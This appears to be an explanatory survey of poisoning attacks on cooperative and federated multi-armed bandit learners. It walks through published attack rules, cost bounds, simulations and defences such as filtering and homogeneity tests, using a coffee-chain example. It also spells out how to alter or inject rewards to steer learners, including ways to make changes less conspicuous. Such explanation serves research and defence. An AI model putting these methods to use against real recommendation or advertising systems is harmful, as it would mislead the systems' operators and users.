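# Poisoning attacks on cooperative, multi-agent and federated bandit learners

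## Bandit learners that pool their observations, and how they can be misled

A multi-armed bandit is a decision problem in which a learner repeatedly picks one of several options, whose average rewards it does not know, and observes only the reward of the option it picked. The options are called arms and each choice a pull, after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". Commercial systems use bandit algorithms to choose news articles, advertisements and search results, and *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Li and colleagues, 2018) also lists allocating medical treatment among their uses.

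Several learners that face the same arms can pool their observations and learn faster than any of them would alone. Such groups are called cooperative or multi-agent bandits, and usually federated bandits when the members, known as clients, report to a central server. A poisoning attack falsifies the data a learner learns from, and when learners share data, one falsified reward or one dishonest member can mislead agents that the attacker never tampered with. Almost all research on the problem consists of theorems and simulations, so each result holds only under the assumptions of its model.

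### Arms, regret and the UCB rule

A coffee shop sells several blends, and its software chooses one for each customer, who rates the cup between 0 and 1. Blend A would average 0.6 over many customers and blend B 0.5, but the software starts without these averages. Each cup of B provides information about B but is rated, on average, 0.1 lower than a cup of A. The software therefore has to divide its rounds between exploration (pulling an arm, here serving a blend, to learn about it) and exploitation (pulling the arm that looks best so far).

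Regret measures how well a learner does this. Write T for the number of rounds, K for the number of arms, μ* for the average reward of the best arm, and Δ for the gap between the best arm's average and another arm's. Then

regret = T·μ* − expected total of the average rewards of the arms pulled

which comes to the same thing as adding up, over all the inferior arms, the arm's gap times the expected number of times the learner pulls it. If the shop serves B to everyone, its regret grows by 0.1 per customer without end. That is linear regret. A good learner has sublinear regret: the total grows more slowly than T, so the average loss per round tends to zero.

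A greedy learner, which tries each arm once and then always pulls the one with the higher average, can settle on the worse arm. If the first customer served A rates it 0.1 and the first served B rates it 0.5, the software keeps serving B, whose average stays near 0.5, and never collects the second rating of A that would correct the mistake. The monograph *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) uses this failure to motivate deliberate exploration, then introduces the principle of optimism, which is to treat each arm as if it were as good as the data still allow.

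The UCB rule (for "upper confidence bound") puts optimism into a formula. In round t the learner computes an index for each arm and pulls the arm with the highest:

index = observed average + √( c · log t / (2n) )

Here n is the number of rewards observed from that arm, log is the natural logarithm, and c is a constant that the designer sets. The second term is the uncertainty bonus. It shrinks as n grows, and it creeps up for an arm that the learner leaves alone, because log t keeps rising. Setting c = 4 gives UCB1, the classic version from 2002. (Several papers write α for this constant, and some place it differently under the root.)

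Suppose the shop has served 1,000 cups: 900 of A, averaging 0.60, and 100 of B, averaging 0.50. With c = 4, the bonus for A is √(2 × 6.91 / 900), about 0.12, so its index is 0.72. The bonus for B is √(2 × 6.91 / 100), about 0.37, so its index is 0.87. The next customer therefore gets B, despite its lower average, because that average is less certain after 100 cups than A's is after 900. If the other numbers did not change, B would lose its lead once its total reached about 276 cups.

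The same reasoning gives a rough count of mistakes over the long run. Once the learner has pulled the best arm very often, that arm's index is close to its true average, so the learner pulls an inferior arm only while that arm's bonus exceeds its gap Δ. The bonus falls below Δ when n passes c · log T / (2Δ²). For the shop, with a gap of 0.1 and a million customers, that means about 2,800 cups of B and a regret of about 280, compared with 100,000 for always serving B. Each inferior arm adds regret of order log T / Δ, so K arms add order K log T when the gaps are fixed. Proofs require larger constants than this sketch.

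No sensible learner's regret can grow more slowly than logarithmically. Lai and Robbins proved this lower bound in 1985, and Auer and colleagues proved in 2002 that the regret of UCB1 grows at most logarithmically, as *Branching Time Active Inference* (2021) recounts. The guarantee weakens when the gap between arms may be arbitrarily small, since nearly equal arms take a long time to tell apart. In that worst case, the best achievable regret is of order √(KT).

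### What pooling buys

The chain now has M shops, each with its own software and customers. In the standard cooperative model, every agent can pull every arm. Agents that pull the same arm in the same round receive independent rewards, so they do not compete. The group's regret is the sum of its members' regrets.

If the shops learn separately, each has to serve its own 2,800 cups of B, so twenty shops serve 56,000. If every shop adds every rating from the chain to its own record, the n in the formula counts cups served anywhere in the chain. The bonus for B then shrinks twenty times as fast, and the whole chain needs about 2,800 cups of B, or 140 per shop. *Adversarial Attacks on Cooperative Multi-agent Bandits* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) states that, in general, cooperative algorithms achieve group regret of order K log T, while M agents learning alone incur order MK log T. Per agent,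 the best cooperative algorithms reduce regret from order K log T to order (K/M) log T.

*Distributed Bandits with Heterogeneous Agents* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) proves a version of this for agents whose sets of arms only partly overlap. In its CO-UCB algorithm, each agent runs the UCB rule on all the rewards that any agent has reported. The group regret matches the lower bound up to a constant factor as long as messages do not arrive too late. The paper assumes that agents share honestly. It also reports simulations on click rates drawn from an advertising dataset, with 30,000 rounds and ten repetitions per setting. In the first, each agent had 6 of 20 arms and the number of agents rose from 5 to 105. Total regret climbed steeply with the number of agents when they did not cooperate, but it stopped rising at around 65 agents when they did, so the regret per agent fell.

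Two other experiments in the paper show when cooperation helps less. With ten agents and 100 arms, the advantage of cooperation shrank as the agents' sets of arms overlapped less, which makes sense, since a rating of a blend that only one shop sells doesn't help the others. Delaying messages by 1,000 to 5,000 rounds on average also raised the group's regret toward that of agents working alone.

### What the agents send one another

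The gain is largest when every learner sees every observation immediately, but that takes many messages. With twenty shops and a million rounds, CO-UCB would send about 380 million reports, because each shop reports every cup to the 19 others. Much of the research on cooperative bandits therefore aims for the same regret with less communication. The form of the messages also determines what a false message can do.

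Agents can communicate less by sending running totals or averages at intervals. In *Cooperative Multi-agent Bandits* (Yang, Hajiesmaili and colleagues, 2023), all agents hold a common average for each arm, fixed at the last exchange. Between exchanges, each agent estimates the group's current average by assuming that the others' new rewards resemble its own. When that estimate differs from the common average by more than a threshold, the agent calls for an exchange, in which all agents send their accumulated sums and receive a new common average. The number of messages is of order KM log(1/Δ), which does not depend on T, and each agent's regret stays at the optimal (K/M) log T. Because a single exchanged total can summarize thousands of pulls, a single false total can carry the weight of thousands of pulls.

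Agents can also send a much shorter message, an arm recommendation, which contains no rewards, only the name of the arm the agent currently rates best, and takes only a few bits. *Robust Multi-Agent Multi-Armed Bandits* (Vial, Shakkottai and Srikant, 2020) describes the standard scheme. Each agent actively tries only a small set of arms, some permanent and two that may change. At increasingly long intervals it asks one other agent, picked at random, for a recommendation, and the recommended arm replaces the worse of the two changeable ones. The best arm spreads through the group in this way, each agent explores only a fraction of the K arms, and if every agent is honest the regret per agent is again of order (K/M) log T. The paper's two applications are a search engine whose many machines each decide which advertisement to show, and diners who choose restaurants partly by reading each other's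 reviews.

In a leader-follower scheme, one agent does nearly all the exploring and the others pull whichever arm the leader currently estimates to be best. A network may have several leaders. In *Cooperative Multi-Agent Bandits with Heavy Tails* (2020), each follower copies the latest action it has observed from its own leader. Leaders are therefore obvious targets for an attacker. Group regret can be optimal, and the number of messages need not grow with T, but the leader incurs almost all the regret, which is of order K log T. Yang and colleagues (2023) object that this can be unacceptable in practice, since one badly performing drone in a swarm may crash into the rest.

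In the federated setting, clients send reports to a server, which combines them and returns the result, and they do not communicate with each other directly. The same arrangement is used in reinforcement learning, a more general setting where actions also change the situation the learner faces next. Maity and Mitra (2026) analyse reinforcement learning agents that learn through a server when some of the agents are adversarial, in *Learning from Unreliable Trajectories*. The clients depend on how the server combines reports, and a plain average weights every client's report equally, whether or not the client is honest.

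### Two threat models

Two quite different situations are called attacks on cooperative bandits, and results about one often do not apply to the other.

In the first case, every agent is honest and an outsider tampers with the rewards. For example, someone gets into the rating tablets at one coffee shop and changes customers' scores before the software records them, so the shop unknowingly reports false ratings to the chain. Jun and colleagues point out that this could happen in large commercial systems, where separate modules choose the arm, collect the reward and update the learner. An attacker could interfere when the system joins the reward to the record of the chosen arm, or when it sends that record to the learning module.

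Zuo and colleagues formalize this for a group. The attacker selects some of the agents, sees the true rewards of all agents, and may alter the selected agents' rewards before they receive them. The attack cost is the sum of the absolute sizes of these alterations over all rounds, so turning a rating of 0.9 into 0.4 adds 0.5. This measures how much the data change, but not how hard it is to break in or how likely someone is to notice. One large change counts the same as many small ones that add up to the same total.

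Work on defences uses the same model but caps the adversary's total change at a corruption budget C, to find how much extra regret the learners suffer as C grows. Hu, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Robust Decentralized Multi-armed Bandits*, measure corruption slightly differently from the attack papers. Their adversary fixes its changes to all K arms before the agents choose, and the largest change to any arm, pulled or not, counts towards C in each round. This makes little difference against a deterministic rule like UCB, since anyone with the full history can compute the next pull, but it makes a large difference against a learner that picks arms at random, because changes to arms that nobody pulls also count.

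In the second threat model, the rewards are genuine but some agents lie. For example, the manager of one shop might send the chain invented ratings or recommend a blend that customers dislike. A dishonest agent, called "Byzantine" or "malicious" in the literature, may pull any arm, send any message in any round, and tell different neighbours different things. The model sets no attack budget and does not penalise lying, but it limits how many agents can lie. Hu and colleagues assume that at most a share α of any honest agent's neighbours is dishonest, with α below one half, and that the algorithm knows α. Honest agents do not know which of their neighbours are lying.

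Vial and colleagues allow agents to collude, to watch every honest agent's pulls and rewards, or to recommend good arms for a long time to earn trust before recommending bad ones. They concede that "malicious" is something of a misnomer, because the model also covers a broken machine that sends meaningless data. Researchers assume the worst case so that a guarantee holds whatever causes the bad recommendations.

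Hu and colleagues come close to describing a dishonest agent as an attacked agent with an infinite budget. The comparison is fair for the agent's neighbours, since a liar can send anything that an attacked agent would have sent, but the two settings differ in two ways. First, the analysis under reward corruption covers the regret of all agents, including those whose rewards the adversary changed, while under dishonesty it covers only the honest agents. Second, an honest agent can use its own rewards to check what a dishonest agent tells it. If a dishonest colleague recommends blend B, an honest shop can serve B for a while and read its own customers' ratings. If an outsider is changing the ratings in that shop, serving B again only produces more false data. Defences against dishonest agents rely on this ability to check, whether they block agents that give bad advice or discard reports that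 look extreme.

### What an attacker may want

An attacker's most ambitious aim is to make agents pull a target arm in almost every round. The attack succeeds if each agent pulls the target in all but a sublinear number of the T rounds and the attack cost is also sublinear in T, so that the cost per round tends to zero. If the target is not the best arm, each agent's regret then grows linearly, at a rate equal to the target's gap. An attacker can also aim to keep the learner away from some arm. Jun and colleagues give the example of an attacker who stops a news site from showing an important article to certain readers.

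A single target arm makes less sense when agents have different arms to choose from, because some agents may not have the target. In that setting, Zuo and colleagues' attacker instead tries to make as many agents as possible suffer linear regret, whichever inferior arms they pull, while keeping its total corruption of the rewards sublinear in T. The sublinear limit matters in both settings because an attacker with a budget proportional to T could rewrite every reward, and its success would not show any weakness in the learner.

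A much more modest aim, which arises mainly with dishonest agents, is to cancel the benefit of pooling, so that honest agents still find the best arm but no faster than they would alone. Vial and colleagues proved that a single dishonest agent can do this to the basic recommendation scheme by repeatedly recommending bad arms. The honest agents accept and test each suggestion, and over time they explore all the inferior arms that cooperation was supposed to spare them. Each honest agent's regret returns to order K log T. With twenty agents, this is roughly twenty times the regret expected with pooling, but it is still sublinear, so the attack is much less severe than steering the group to a target arm. An organisation that joined the group only to learn faster would still gain nothing and would bear the communication overhead.

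### The attack on a single learner

Attacks on groups build on a result for a single learner. Jun and colleagues proved that an attacker can make a UCB learner pull a chosen arm in all but order log T of T rounds by changing the rewards by a total of order log T. The attacker doesn't need to know any arm's true average reward in advance.

Whenever the learner pulls an arm other than the target, the attacker lowers the reward just enough to push that arm's observed average below the target's, with a margin for chance error and a further margin that the attacker chooses. The attacker leaves the target's own rewards unchanged. Each pull also raises the arm's count, which shrinks its bonus, so the learner becomes more confident in the falsely low average. A UCB learner returns to seemingly inferior arms only about log T times, so the attacker has to alter only about log T rewards. Raising the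 target's rewards instead would mean altering the reward in nearly every round, because the learner would pull the target in nearly all of them.

If the chosen margin equals the standard deviation of the rewards, the theorem allows at most 147 pulls of the other arm in a two-armed problem with ten million rounds. In a simulation with the same number of rounds, the attacked learner pulled the inferior target arm in all but 2, while a learner that was not attacked pulled it 156 times. Most of the total change to the rewards came near the beginning, when large changes drag the other arm's average down, and the total grew slowly after that.

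Those early changes are also the weak point of the result. The proof assumes that the attacker can subtract any amount from a reward, and Jun and colleagues acknowledge that rewards with a limited range need a new analysis. On a scale from 0 to 1, a customer's rating of 0.7 can drop only to 0, so the attacker might have to spread the same reduction over many cups. The proof also assumes a plain UCB learner with no defence and an attacker that sees every reward before the learner does. Under these conditions, the attack relies only on the learner using the UCB rule. The cooperative algorithms above use that rule or close relatives of it, but Zuo and colleagues need to alter only one agent's rewards to steer all the agents.

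## Steering the whole group by altering one agent's rewards

The agents in CO-UCB all apply the UCB rule to the same pooled rewards, so they compute the same indices and pull the same arm in each round. Zuo and colleagues use this shared behavior to extend the attack on a single learner to a whole group. A false reward at one agent enters every agent's averages, where it counts as much as a genuine one. They choose the arm with the lowest average reward as the target because it is the hardest to promote.

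### The rule for altering rewards

The attacker picks one agent and leaves the rewards of the other M − 1 agents alone. In each round it sees which arm the agents pulled and what rewards all of them received. If they pulled the target arm, the attacker does nothing. If they pulled another arm, k, it lowers the chosen agent's reward by the smallest amount that satisfies

pooled average of k ≤ pooled average of the target − 2β(N) − Δ₀

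A pooled average is the average of every reward that the group has recorded for an arm. N is the number of times the group has pulled the target, and Δ₀ is a margin that the attacker chooses. The remaining term allows for chance:

β(N) = √( log(π²KN²/(3δ)) / (2N) )

Here δ is the failure probability the attacker accepts. With probability at least 1 − δ, every arm's genuine rewards average within β of its true value throughout the process. The attacker never alters the target's rewards, so the target's pooled average may be too high by β(N) now and too low by as much later. Subtracting 2β(N) keeps arm k below the target even if the target's average falls by that amount. This allowance shrinks quickly as the target is pulled. With 20 arms and δ = 0.1, β is 0.56 after 20 pulls and 0.004 after a million.

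Suppose twenty agents have pulled the target arm so often that the allowance hardly matters. The target's pooled average is 1.0, the margin is 0.1, and arm k has a true mean of 3. The group has pulled k 400 times, and the attacker has held k's pooled average at 0.9, so its recorded rewards add up to 360. Now all twenty agents pull k again and receive rewards averaging 3. The total rises to 420 over 420 pulls, an average of 1.0. To bring the average back to 0.9, the attacker has to cut the total to 378, so it subtracts 42 from the chosen agent's reward, which turns a 3 into −39.

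The attacker needs the group's pooled data and some idea of how noisy the rewards are. The formula for β above suits rewards with a standard deviation of up to about one half. The attacker does not need to know any arm's true average or the constant c in the learners' uncertainty bonus, although the total change it must make to the rewards depends on c.

### Why a few pulls and a limited change are enough

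The proof rests on two lemmas. The first limits how often the group pulls any arm other than the target. Suppose the agents pull arm k in round t. After their previous pull of k, the attacker left its pooled average at least 2β + Δ₀ below the target's. Since then k's average has not moved, and the target's has fallen by at most 2β, so k is still at least Δ₀ behind. The UCB rule chose k anyway, which means that k's bonus exceeds the target's bonus by at least Δ₀. If n is the number of times the group has pulled k, then

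√( c · log t / (2n) ) ≥ Δ₀, and therefore n ≤ c · log t / (2Δ₀²)

This is the usual bound on pulls of an inferior arm, with Δ₀ in place of the real gap. The agents behave as if the target were the best arm by a margin of Δ₀.

The second lemma limits the total change to arm k's rewards. The attacker lowers k's pooled average only to the ceiling, so the total it removes is n times the gap between the average of k's genuine rewards and the ceiling. This gap is at most the true difference between k and the target, plus Δ₀, plus four chance terms of size β.

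Theorem 1 adds these up over the K − 1 other arms. With probability at least 1 − δ, the agents pull the target in all but (K − 1) · c log T / (2Δ₀²) of their MT pulls, and the attacker's cost is at most

( c · log T / (2Δ₀²) ) × the sum, over the other arms, of (true difference from the target + Δ₀)

plus a smaller term that grows roughly like √(log T). For fixed gaps and a fixed margin, the cost is of order K log T. The number of agents M does not appear in it, and Zuo and colleagues take this as a sign of how vulnerable cooperative bandits are, since adding agents doesn't raise the price of misleading them.

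The simulation uses 20 arms, 20 agents, 100,000 rounds, c = 4 and a margin of 0.1. With these settings, the first lemma limits the whole group to about 2,303 pulls of each non-target arm. Across the 19 non-target arms, that is about 43,700 of the group's 2,000,000 pulls (2.2%), or on average about 2,200 of each agent's 100,000 rounds.

The attack cost is larger at this scale than the word "logarithmic" suggests. The simulation draws the average rewards at random between 0 and 5. If they were evenly spaced 0.25 apart, the main term of the bound would be about 114,000, or 1.1 per round. The damage would still be much greater, since twenty agents who pull the worst arm instead of the best would lose about 9.5 million in reward over the same period. The cost per round also falls over time, because the bound rises only to about 159,000 after ten million rounds, or 0.016 per round.

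### The simulation

Zuo and colleagues ran CO-UCB ten times in each of three cases: without an attack, with the attack on one agent, and with an attack that applies the same rule to all twenty agents. The rewards were Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.1. Without an attack, the average regret fell towards zero and the agents rarely pulled the target. Under either attack, the agents settled on the target and their regret grew linearly. The two attacks produced almost the same curves for the agents' regret and for the attacker's average cost per round, and that cost tended to zero in both cases.

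The algebra predicts this close match because the agents use only the sum and the number of rewards for each arm, so the attacker has to reduce the sum by the same amount wherever it makes the change. The simulation confirms the theorem in one artificial setting. It doesn't show how well the attack would work on rewards from a real system, or against agents that check the rewards they receive.

### Groups that communicate rarely, and groups with a leader

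Unlike CO-UCB, most practical algorithms don't share every reward immediately. Zuo and colleagues adapt their attack to two algorithms that communicate differently, and they give theorems for both but no simulations.

The amount of communication in UCB-TCOM grows only like log log T. In each phase, all agents pull the same arm until the group's number of pulls of that arm has grown by a fixed factor, and only then report their rewards and update their averages. The attacker keeps its own running average of the arm, including rewards the agents have not yet shared, and applies the rule in every round using the target's last shared average. When the phase ends, the chosen agent reports a total that already cancels out the others' genuine rewards. Infrequent communication does not protect the group because the attacker alters the rewards before any agent sends a message.

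The cost stays of order K log T, but the phases increase it somewhat. The agents must finish a phase before they learn that the arm looks bad, so the limit on pulls grows by the factor that sets the phase length. If each phase doubled an arm's count, the limit in the setting above would be about 4,600 pulls per non-target arm instead of 2,303.

DPE2 is a leader-follower algorithm whose leader explores by trying arms that might still be better than the one it currently ranks first. The attacker only has to make the target look best to the leader, so it alters only the leader's rewards. For simplicity, Zuo and colleagues replace DPE2's own index with the ordinary UCB index. They prove that under this attack the agents pull the target in all but order K log T of the rounds after a start-up period, again at an attack cost of order K log T. The guarantee holds only after a minimum number of rounds,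 which is about 43,000 for the settings of the CO-UCB simulation.

The cost bounds don't show that the two kinds of group require changes of different size and frequency. In CO-UCB, the altered reward has to make up for the genuine rewards of all the other agents. In the model of DPE2 that Zuo and colleagues analyse, only the leader's own rewards enter its estimates, so each change needs to offset just the reward it alters. If an arm's mean reward is 2 higher than the target's, the attacker makes about 2,300 changes of about 2.1 each to the leader's rewards in DPE2, and about 115 changes of about 42 each to one agent's rewards in CO-UCB. The total change is about 4,800 in both cases.

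### One altered reward against M genuine ones

The change of 42 follows directly from the rule, although Zuo and colleagues do not comment on its size. Each time the group pulls arm k, M new rewards arrive that are higher than the ceiling by the gap plus the margin, on average. One agent's reward has to absorb all of that excess, so the change is

M × (true difference between k and the target + Δ₀)

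apart from the allowance for chance. It is proportional to the number of agents. With 200 agents it would be 420. The claim that the cost does not depend on M holds because the group pulls arm k in fewer separate rounds as M grows. The attacker makes fewer changes, and each is larger. Adding up absolute changes treats this as a constant cost, and an attacker who worried about discovery would not.

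A reward of −39 is easy to spot when the true averages lie between 0 and 5 and the standard deviation is 0.1. CO-UCB uses the known range of the averages only to keep its indices within that range. It does not filter rewards, so it includes −39 in the average. A filter that rejected impossible values would stop this version of the attack at the first altered reward.

A group can also check for an attack by comparing its agents' rewards, which a single learner cannot do. All twenty agents pull the same arm in the same round, so nineteen report rewards near 3 and one reports −39. In UCB-TCOM, agents send reward totals at the end of a phase instead of individual rewards, but this does not help the attacker much because the altered agent's average reward for arm k would still be about 42 lower than everyone else's.

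A learner on its own can detect attacks of this kind. *Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), which does not consider groups, reports that a test of homogeneity easily detects the existing attacks on UCB1 and ε-greedy, two common learners. The test checks whether an arm's rewards could all have come from one unchanging distribution. The paper also constructs an attack that avoids detection, and proves that in some bandit problems no undetected attack can succeed.

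The attacker could make its changes less conspicuous by spreading them over more agents. Each change would be about 4.2 if it altered ten of the twenty agents and about 2.1 if it altered all of them, with the total unchanged. Altering only one agent requires less access, but anyone would notice the changes.

The attacker also needs to see more than one agent's rewards. The rule uses the rewards that all M agents received in the current round, and the threat model lets the attacker see them. In the coffee chain, the attacker would have to read the rating tablets in every shop while changing the scores in only one. Zuo and colleagues do not analyse an attacker that sees less, so the following estimate is only a rough calculation. Such an attacker could still read everyone's past rewards through the chosen agent, since CO-UCB shares them, and would have to guess only the other agents' rewards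 in the current round. In the simulation's setting, the sum of those nineteen rewards has a standard deviation of about 0.44, which is small next to a change of 42, so the attacker could simply remove a little extra. The guessing error would matter much more with noisy ratings and small gaps between blends. If ratings had a standard deviation of 0.5, the sum would have a standard deviation of about 2.2, while the excess to cancel for two blends that differ by 0.1, with the same margin of 0.1, would be only about 4.

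Even within the theorem, the attack cost is not fully independent of M. The first lemma bounds the number of pulls of arm k just before the agents pull it again, but M agents then add M pulls at once. The bound per arm should therefore be c log T / (2Δ₀²) + M, which adds a term of order KM to the cost. This correction comes from following the proof through with simultaneous pulls and does not appear in the paper. It adds less than 1% to the bound of 2,303 pulls for twenty agents, but would double it for 2,300 agents. The published bound is therefore accurate for small groups over long periods, but the attack cost does increase for very large groups.

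### Rewards that cannot leave a fixed scale

Real rating scales are bounded, so the attacker cannot change a 3 to −39. If no reward can change by more than D, altering one agent's rewards moves a pooled average by at most D/M, because that agent supplies only 1/M of the rewards. The attack on one agent then fails whenever a better arm's mean reward exceeds the target's by more than D/M.

Suppose an attacker wants the coffee chain to serve blend B, which averages 0.5, instead of blend A, which averages 0.6. In one shop, the attacker can at most change all of A's ratings to 0. With twenty shops, this lowers A's pooled average to 0.57, so A remains ahead. Attacking one shop could work only if the chain had five shops or fewer. With five, A's average would fall to 0.48.

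The attacker can still succeed in the large chain by altering ratings in more shops, and the number of shops it alters now matters a great deal. The table assumes twenty shops, 100,000 customers per shop, c = 4, and an attacker that sets every rating of A to 0 in the shops it controls. The third column shows approximately how many cups of A the whole chain serves before the bonus becomes too small to make up for the false gap. These figures were calculated by applying the UCB formula to this example, not taken from a published experiment.

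| Shops altered | Pooled average of A | Cups of A served | Total change to ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 | nearly all | attack fails |
| 4 | 0.48 | 57,600 | 6,900 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 580 | 170 |
| 20 | 0 | 92 | 55 |

If the attacker can change rewards by any amount, attacking one agent takes as much total change as attacking all of them. If rewards must stay within a fixed range, attacking four agents takes over a hundred times as much change as attacking twenty, and attacking one achieves nothing. Zuo and colleagues' simulation promotes the worst of twenty arms, which is the hardest target under a fixed range. That arm's average reward is probably close to the bottom of the range, which leaves little room to push the other arms' rewards below it.

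A leader-follower group lacks this protection because the leader's estimates come from its own rewards. An attacker in the leader's shop could bring A's recorded average down to 0, and the other nineteen shops would follow the leader to B. Sharing every reward protects CO-UCB against the bounded attack, although it also exposes the algorithm to the unbounded one.

Research on bounded attacks has dealt mainly with single learners. *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification* (Rangi, Xu and colleagues, 2021) analyses a learner whose rewards must stay between 0 and 1. The attacker replaces the reward with 0 whenever the learner pulls an arm other than the target, as in the altered coffee shops. The expected attack cost is of order log T if the target's average reward is above 0, and it rises steeply as that average approaches 0.

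In *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection*, Zeng, He and colleagues (2025) study an attacker that adds fake records instead of altering genuine rewards, as someone might do with fake customer accounts. Each record contains an arm and a reward within the valid range. The attacker can add a record for any arm at any time, regardless of which arm the learner pulled.

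Their attack waits until the learner has pulled a non-target arm log T / δ₀² times, where δ₀ is a parameter that the attacker chooses, and then adds enough of the lowest possible ratings to push the arm's average well below the target's. Take a single coffee shop with 100,000 customers, δ₀ = 0.2 and ratings with a standard deviation of 0.5. The attacker waits until the shop has served 288 cups of A, averaging 0.6, and submits 576 ratings of 0. The average of all 864 ratings is then 0.2. The bonus for A would be only about 0.17 even at the end of the period, so A's index stays below B's average of 0.5 and the shop never serves A again. (This leaves out the allowance for chance error, which would make the attacker wait longer or submit more ratings.)

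The fake ratings also make the learner more certain, because it counts them as pulls and shrinks the bonus, so the attacker can inject them all once and then stop. A second version of the attack submits the ratings in small batches, since a sudden run of bad reviews could trigger an alarm. The delay between batches is short enough that the learner does not return to the arm before the next one. Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested both versions on film ratings from the MovieLens dataset, with ten arms and 100,000 rounds. Under both, the learner chose the target in nearly all rounds after an early period of exploration. The batches, of at most five ratings each, required about as much manipulation in total as a single large injection, or less.

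Neither version is an attack on a group, but CO-UCB's pooled average would treat the fake records in the same way. If one shop's software accepted 576 fake ratings of A and passed them on, they would count as much as 576 ratings spread over twenty shops. A limit on the size of each reward would then no longer protect the chain, because the attacker could add more fake ratings instead of using larger ones. The other shops could easily notice, however, because each agent in CO-UCB reports one reward per round, and a shop under this attack would have to report hundreds more ratings than it had customers. The fixed scale protects CO-UCB only if the agents also enforce one report per agent per round.

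Fake ratings also work poorly when the target arm's average is close to the bottom of the scale. Zeng and colleagues (2025) assume that the lowest permitted rating is well below that average, which gives the attacker room to push the other arms below the target. *Beyond Reward Suppression* (Zeng, Poon and colleagues, 2026) examines the case where that room is missing. In its model, the attacker adds fake ratings to a learner's historical data before the learner starts and can do nothing afterwards.

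When the target is well above the lowest rating, the attack needs on the order of K log T fake ratings. When the target is very close to the lowest rating, the attack needs on the order of T^(2/3) · (K log T)^(1/3), which is still sublinear in T. For ten arms, a million rounds and ratings between 0 and 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, the formula for this second case gives about 124,000 fake ratings, or an eighth of all the data. About two-thirds of the fake ratings in the smallest such attack are top ratings for the target itself, and the rest lower the other arms.

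In their experiments, the older approach did poorly in such cases. The target was a film that only 11 of 669 viewers had rated highly. The older attack, which only lowered the other films' ratings within the permitted scale, left the learner choosing those films in nearly half of the one million rounds. The attack that combined false praise with false criticism made the learner choose the target in every round once the attack began.

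### Whether K log T is the least an attack can cost

Zuo and colleagues say that they cannot tell whether their attack is close to the cheapest possible, because they know of no lower bound on the cost even for a single learner. One existed by then for UCB. Shiliang Zuo (2020), in *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits*, had proved that misleading a UCB learner takes a total change of order at least √(log T), and had given an attack that matches this up to log log T factors. (He is not an author of the paper on groups, which cites his work for a different proof.)

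His attack needs a smaller total change to rewards than that of Jun and colleagues because it uses a growing margin instead of a fixed one. Each time the learner pulls a non-target arm, the attacker pushes the arm's average further below the target's, increasing the margin by 10% per pull. The margin soon exceeds any bonus the learner could assign to the arm. With 100,000 rounds, the learner pulls each non-target arm at most 13 times. If the attacker knows the number of rounds in advance, it can make one large change after a non-target arm's first pull and never act on that arm again.

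The same idea would make the attack on a group much cheaper than Theorem 1 suggests. No published paper carries out this calculation for CO-UCB, and the following sketch leaves out chance error. Suppose all M agents pull arm k together once. The attacker then lowers its pooled average so far below the target's that the bonus, even at the end of the process, cannot make up the difference. The total change for that arm is about

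M × (true difference between k and the target) + √( c · M · log T / 2 )

For twenty agents, 100,000 rounds, c = 4 and a difference of 2, this is about 62, compared with about 4,800 under the margin of 0.1 that Zuo and colleagues used in their simulation. The smaller total grows with the number of agents, M, reaching about 470 per arm with 200 agents and about 4,200 with 2,000. An attack with a small fixed margin keeps its total constant as the group grows, but in small groups it changes rewards by far more than it needs to. With twenty agents, the attack with the smaller total makes a single change of 62 to one agent's reward, which is even easier to notice than a change of 42.

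This saving is not available when rewards are bounded, at least against a single learner. Rangi and colleagues prove that a UCB learner with rewards between 0 and 1 eventually pulls every arm at least log(t/2) times by round t, whatever rewards it sees. Unlike Shiliang Zuo's attacker, an attacker in this setting cannot stop the learner from returning to the other arms, so it has to alter the new rewards each time. If the total change to the rewards is at most (log T)^(1−ε), for any ε between 0 and 1, the learner's regret stays sublinear. This rules out a budget of order √(log T) and means that a successful attack on bounded rewards needs a total change of essentially order log T.

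Zeng and colleagues (2025) state that the cost of their bounded attack is only of order √(log T) if δ₀ grows in proportion to √(log T), but their own assumption prevents δ₀ from growing this way over long periods. The assumption requires the lowest rating to be more than 3σδ₀ below the target's average, where σ is the noise level, and a fixed rating scale limits that distance. Zeng and colleagues (2026) give the cost of the earlier attack as order K log T and prove that their own attacker, which acts only before the learner starts, cannot achieve a lower order.

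These lower bounds all concern a single learner. A group that shares every reward behaves much like a single learner that receives M rewards per pull, so similar limits probably apply to it. But none of these papers proves a lower bound for an attacker that can alter only some of the agents' rewards.

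## Attacks on agents that have different arms to choose from

The attack on a group with identical arms requires little corruption because every agent can move to the target arm and then rarely pulls the others. In many real groups, agents have different arms to choose from. For example, a coffee shop may not stock every blend. Yang and colleagues designed CO-UCB for such groups. Ghaffari, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Multi-Agent Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Corruptions* that earlier research on groups with corrupted rewards mostly assumed identical sets of arms, although differing sets are of more practical interest.

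An agent that cannot pull the target arm has to keep pulling other arms, and its rewards are genuine unless the attacker keeps altering them. Zuo and colleagues use two small examples to prove that the attacker may then need a budget proportional to T. In both examples, arm 1 has the highest average reward and arm 3 the lowest.

### An agent without the target arm

In the first example, agent 1 can pull arms 1, 2 and 3, while agent 2 can pull only arms 1 and 2. The attacker wants agent 1 to pull arm 3 in almost every round.

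Suppose the coffee chain also sells blend C, which averages 0.3. Shop 1 sells A, B and C, shop 2 sells only A and B, and the attacker wants shop 1 to serve C. After 100,000 customers per shop, shop 2 has collected 100,000 ratings, all of A or B. The attacker does best if shop 2 serves only B, because B's average of 0.5 is closer to C's than A's is. The attacker still has to hide a difference of 0.2 between two blends that each have about 100,000 ratings. It could lower every rating of B by 0.2, raise every rating of C by 0.2, or combine the two, and the changes would total 20,000 in each case. With a million customers per shop, they would total 200,000.

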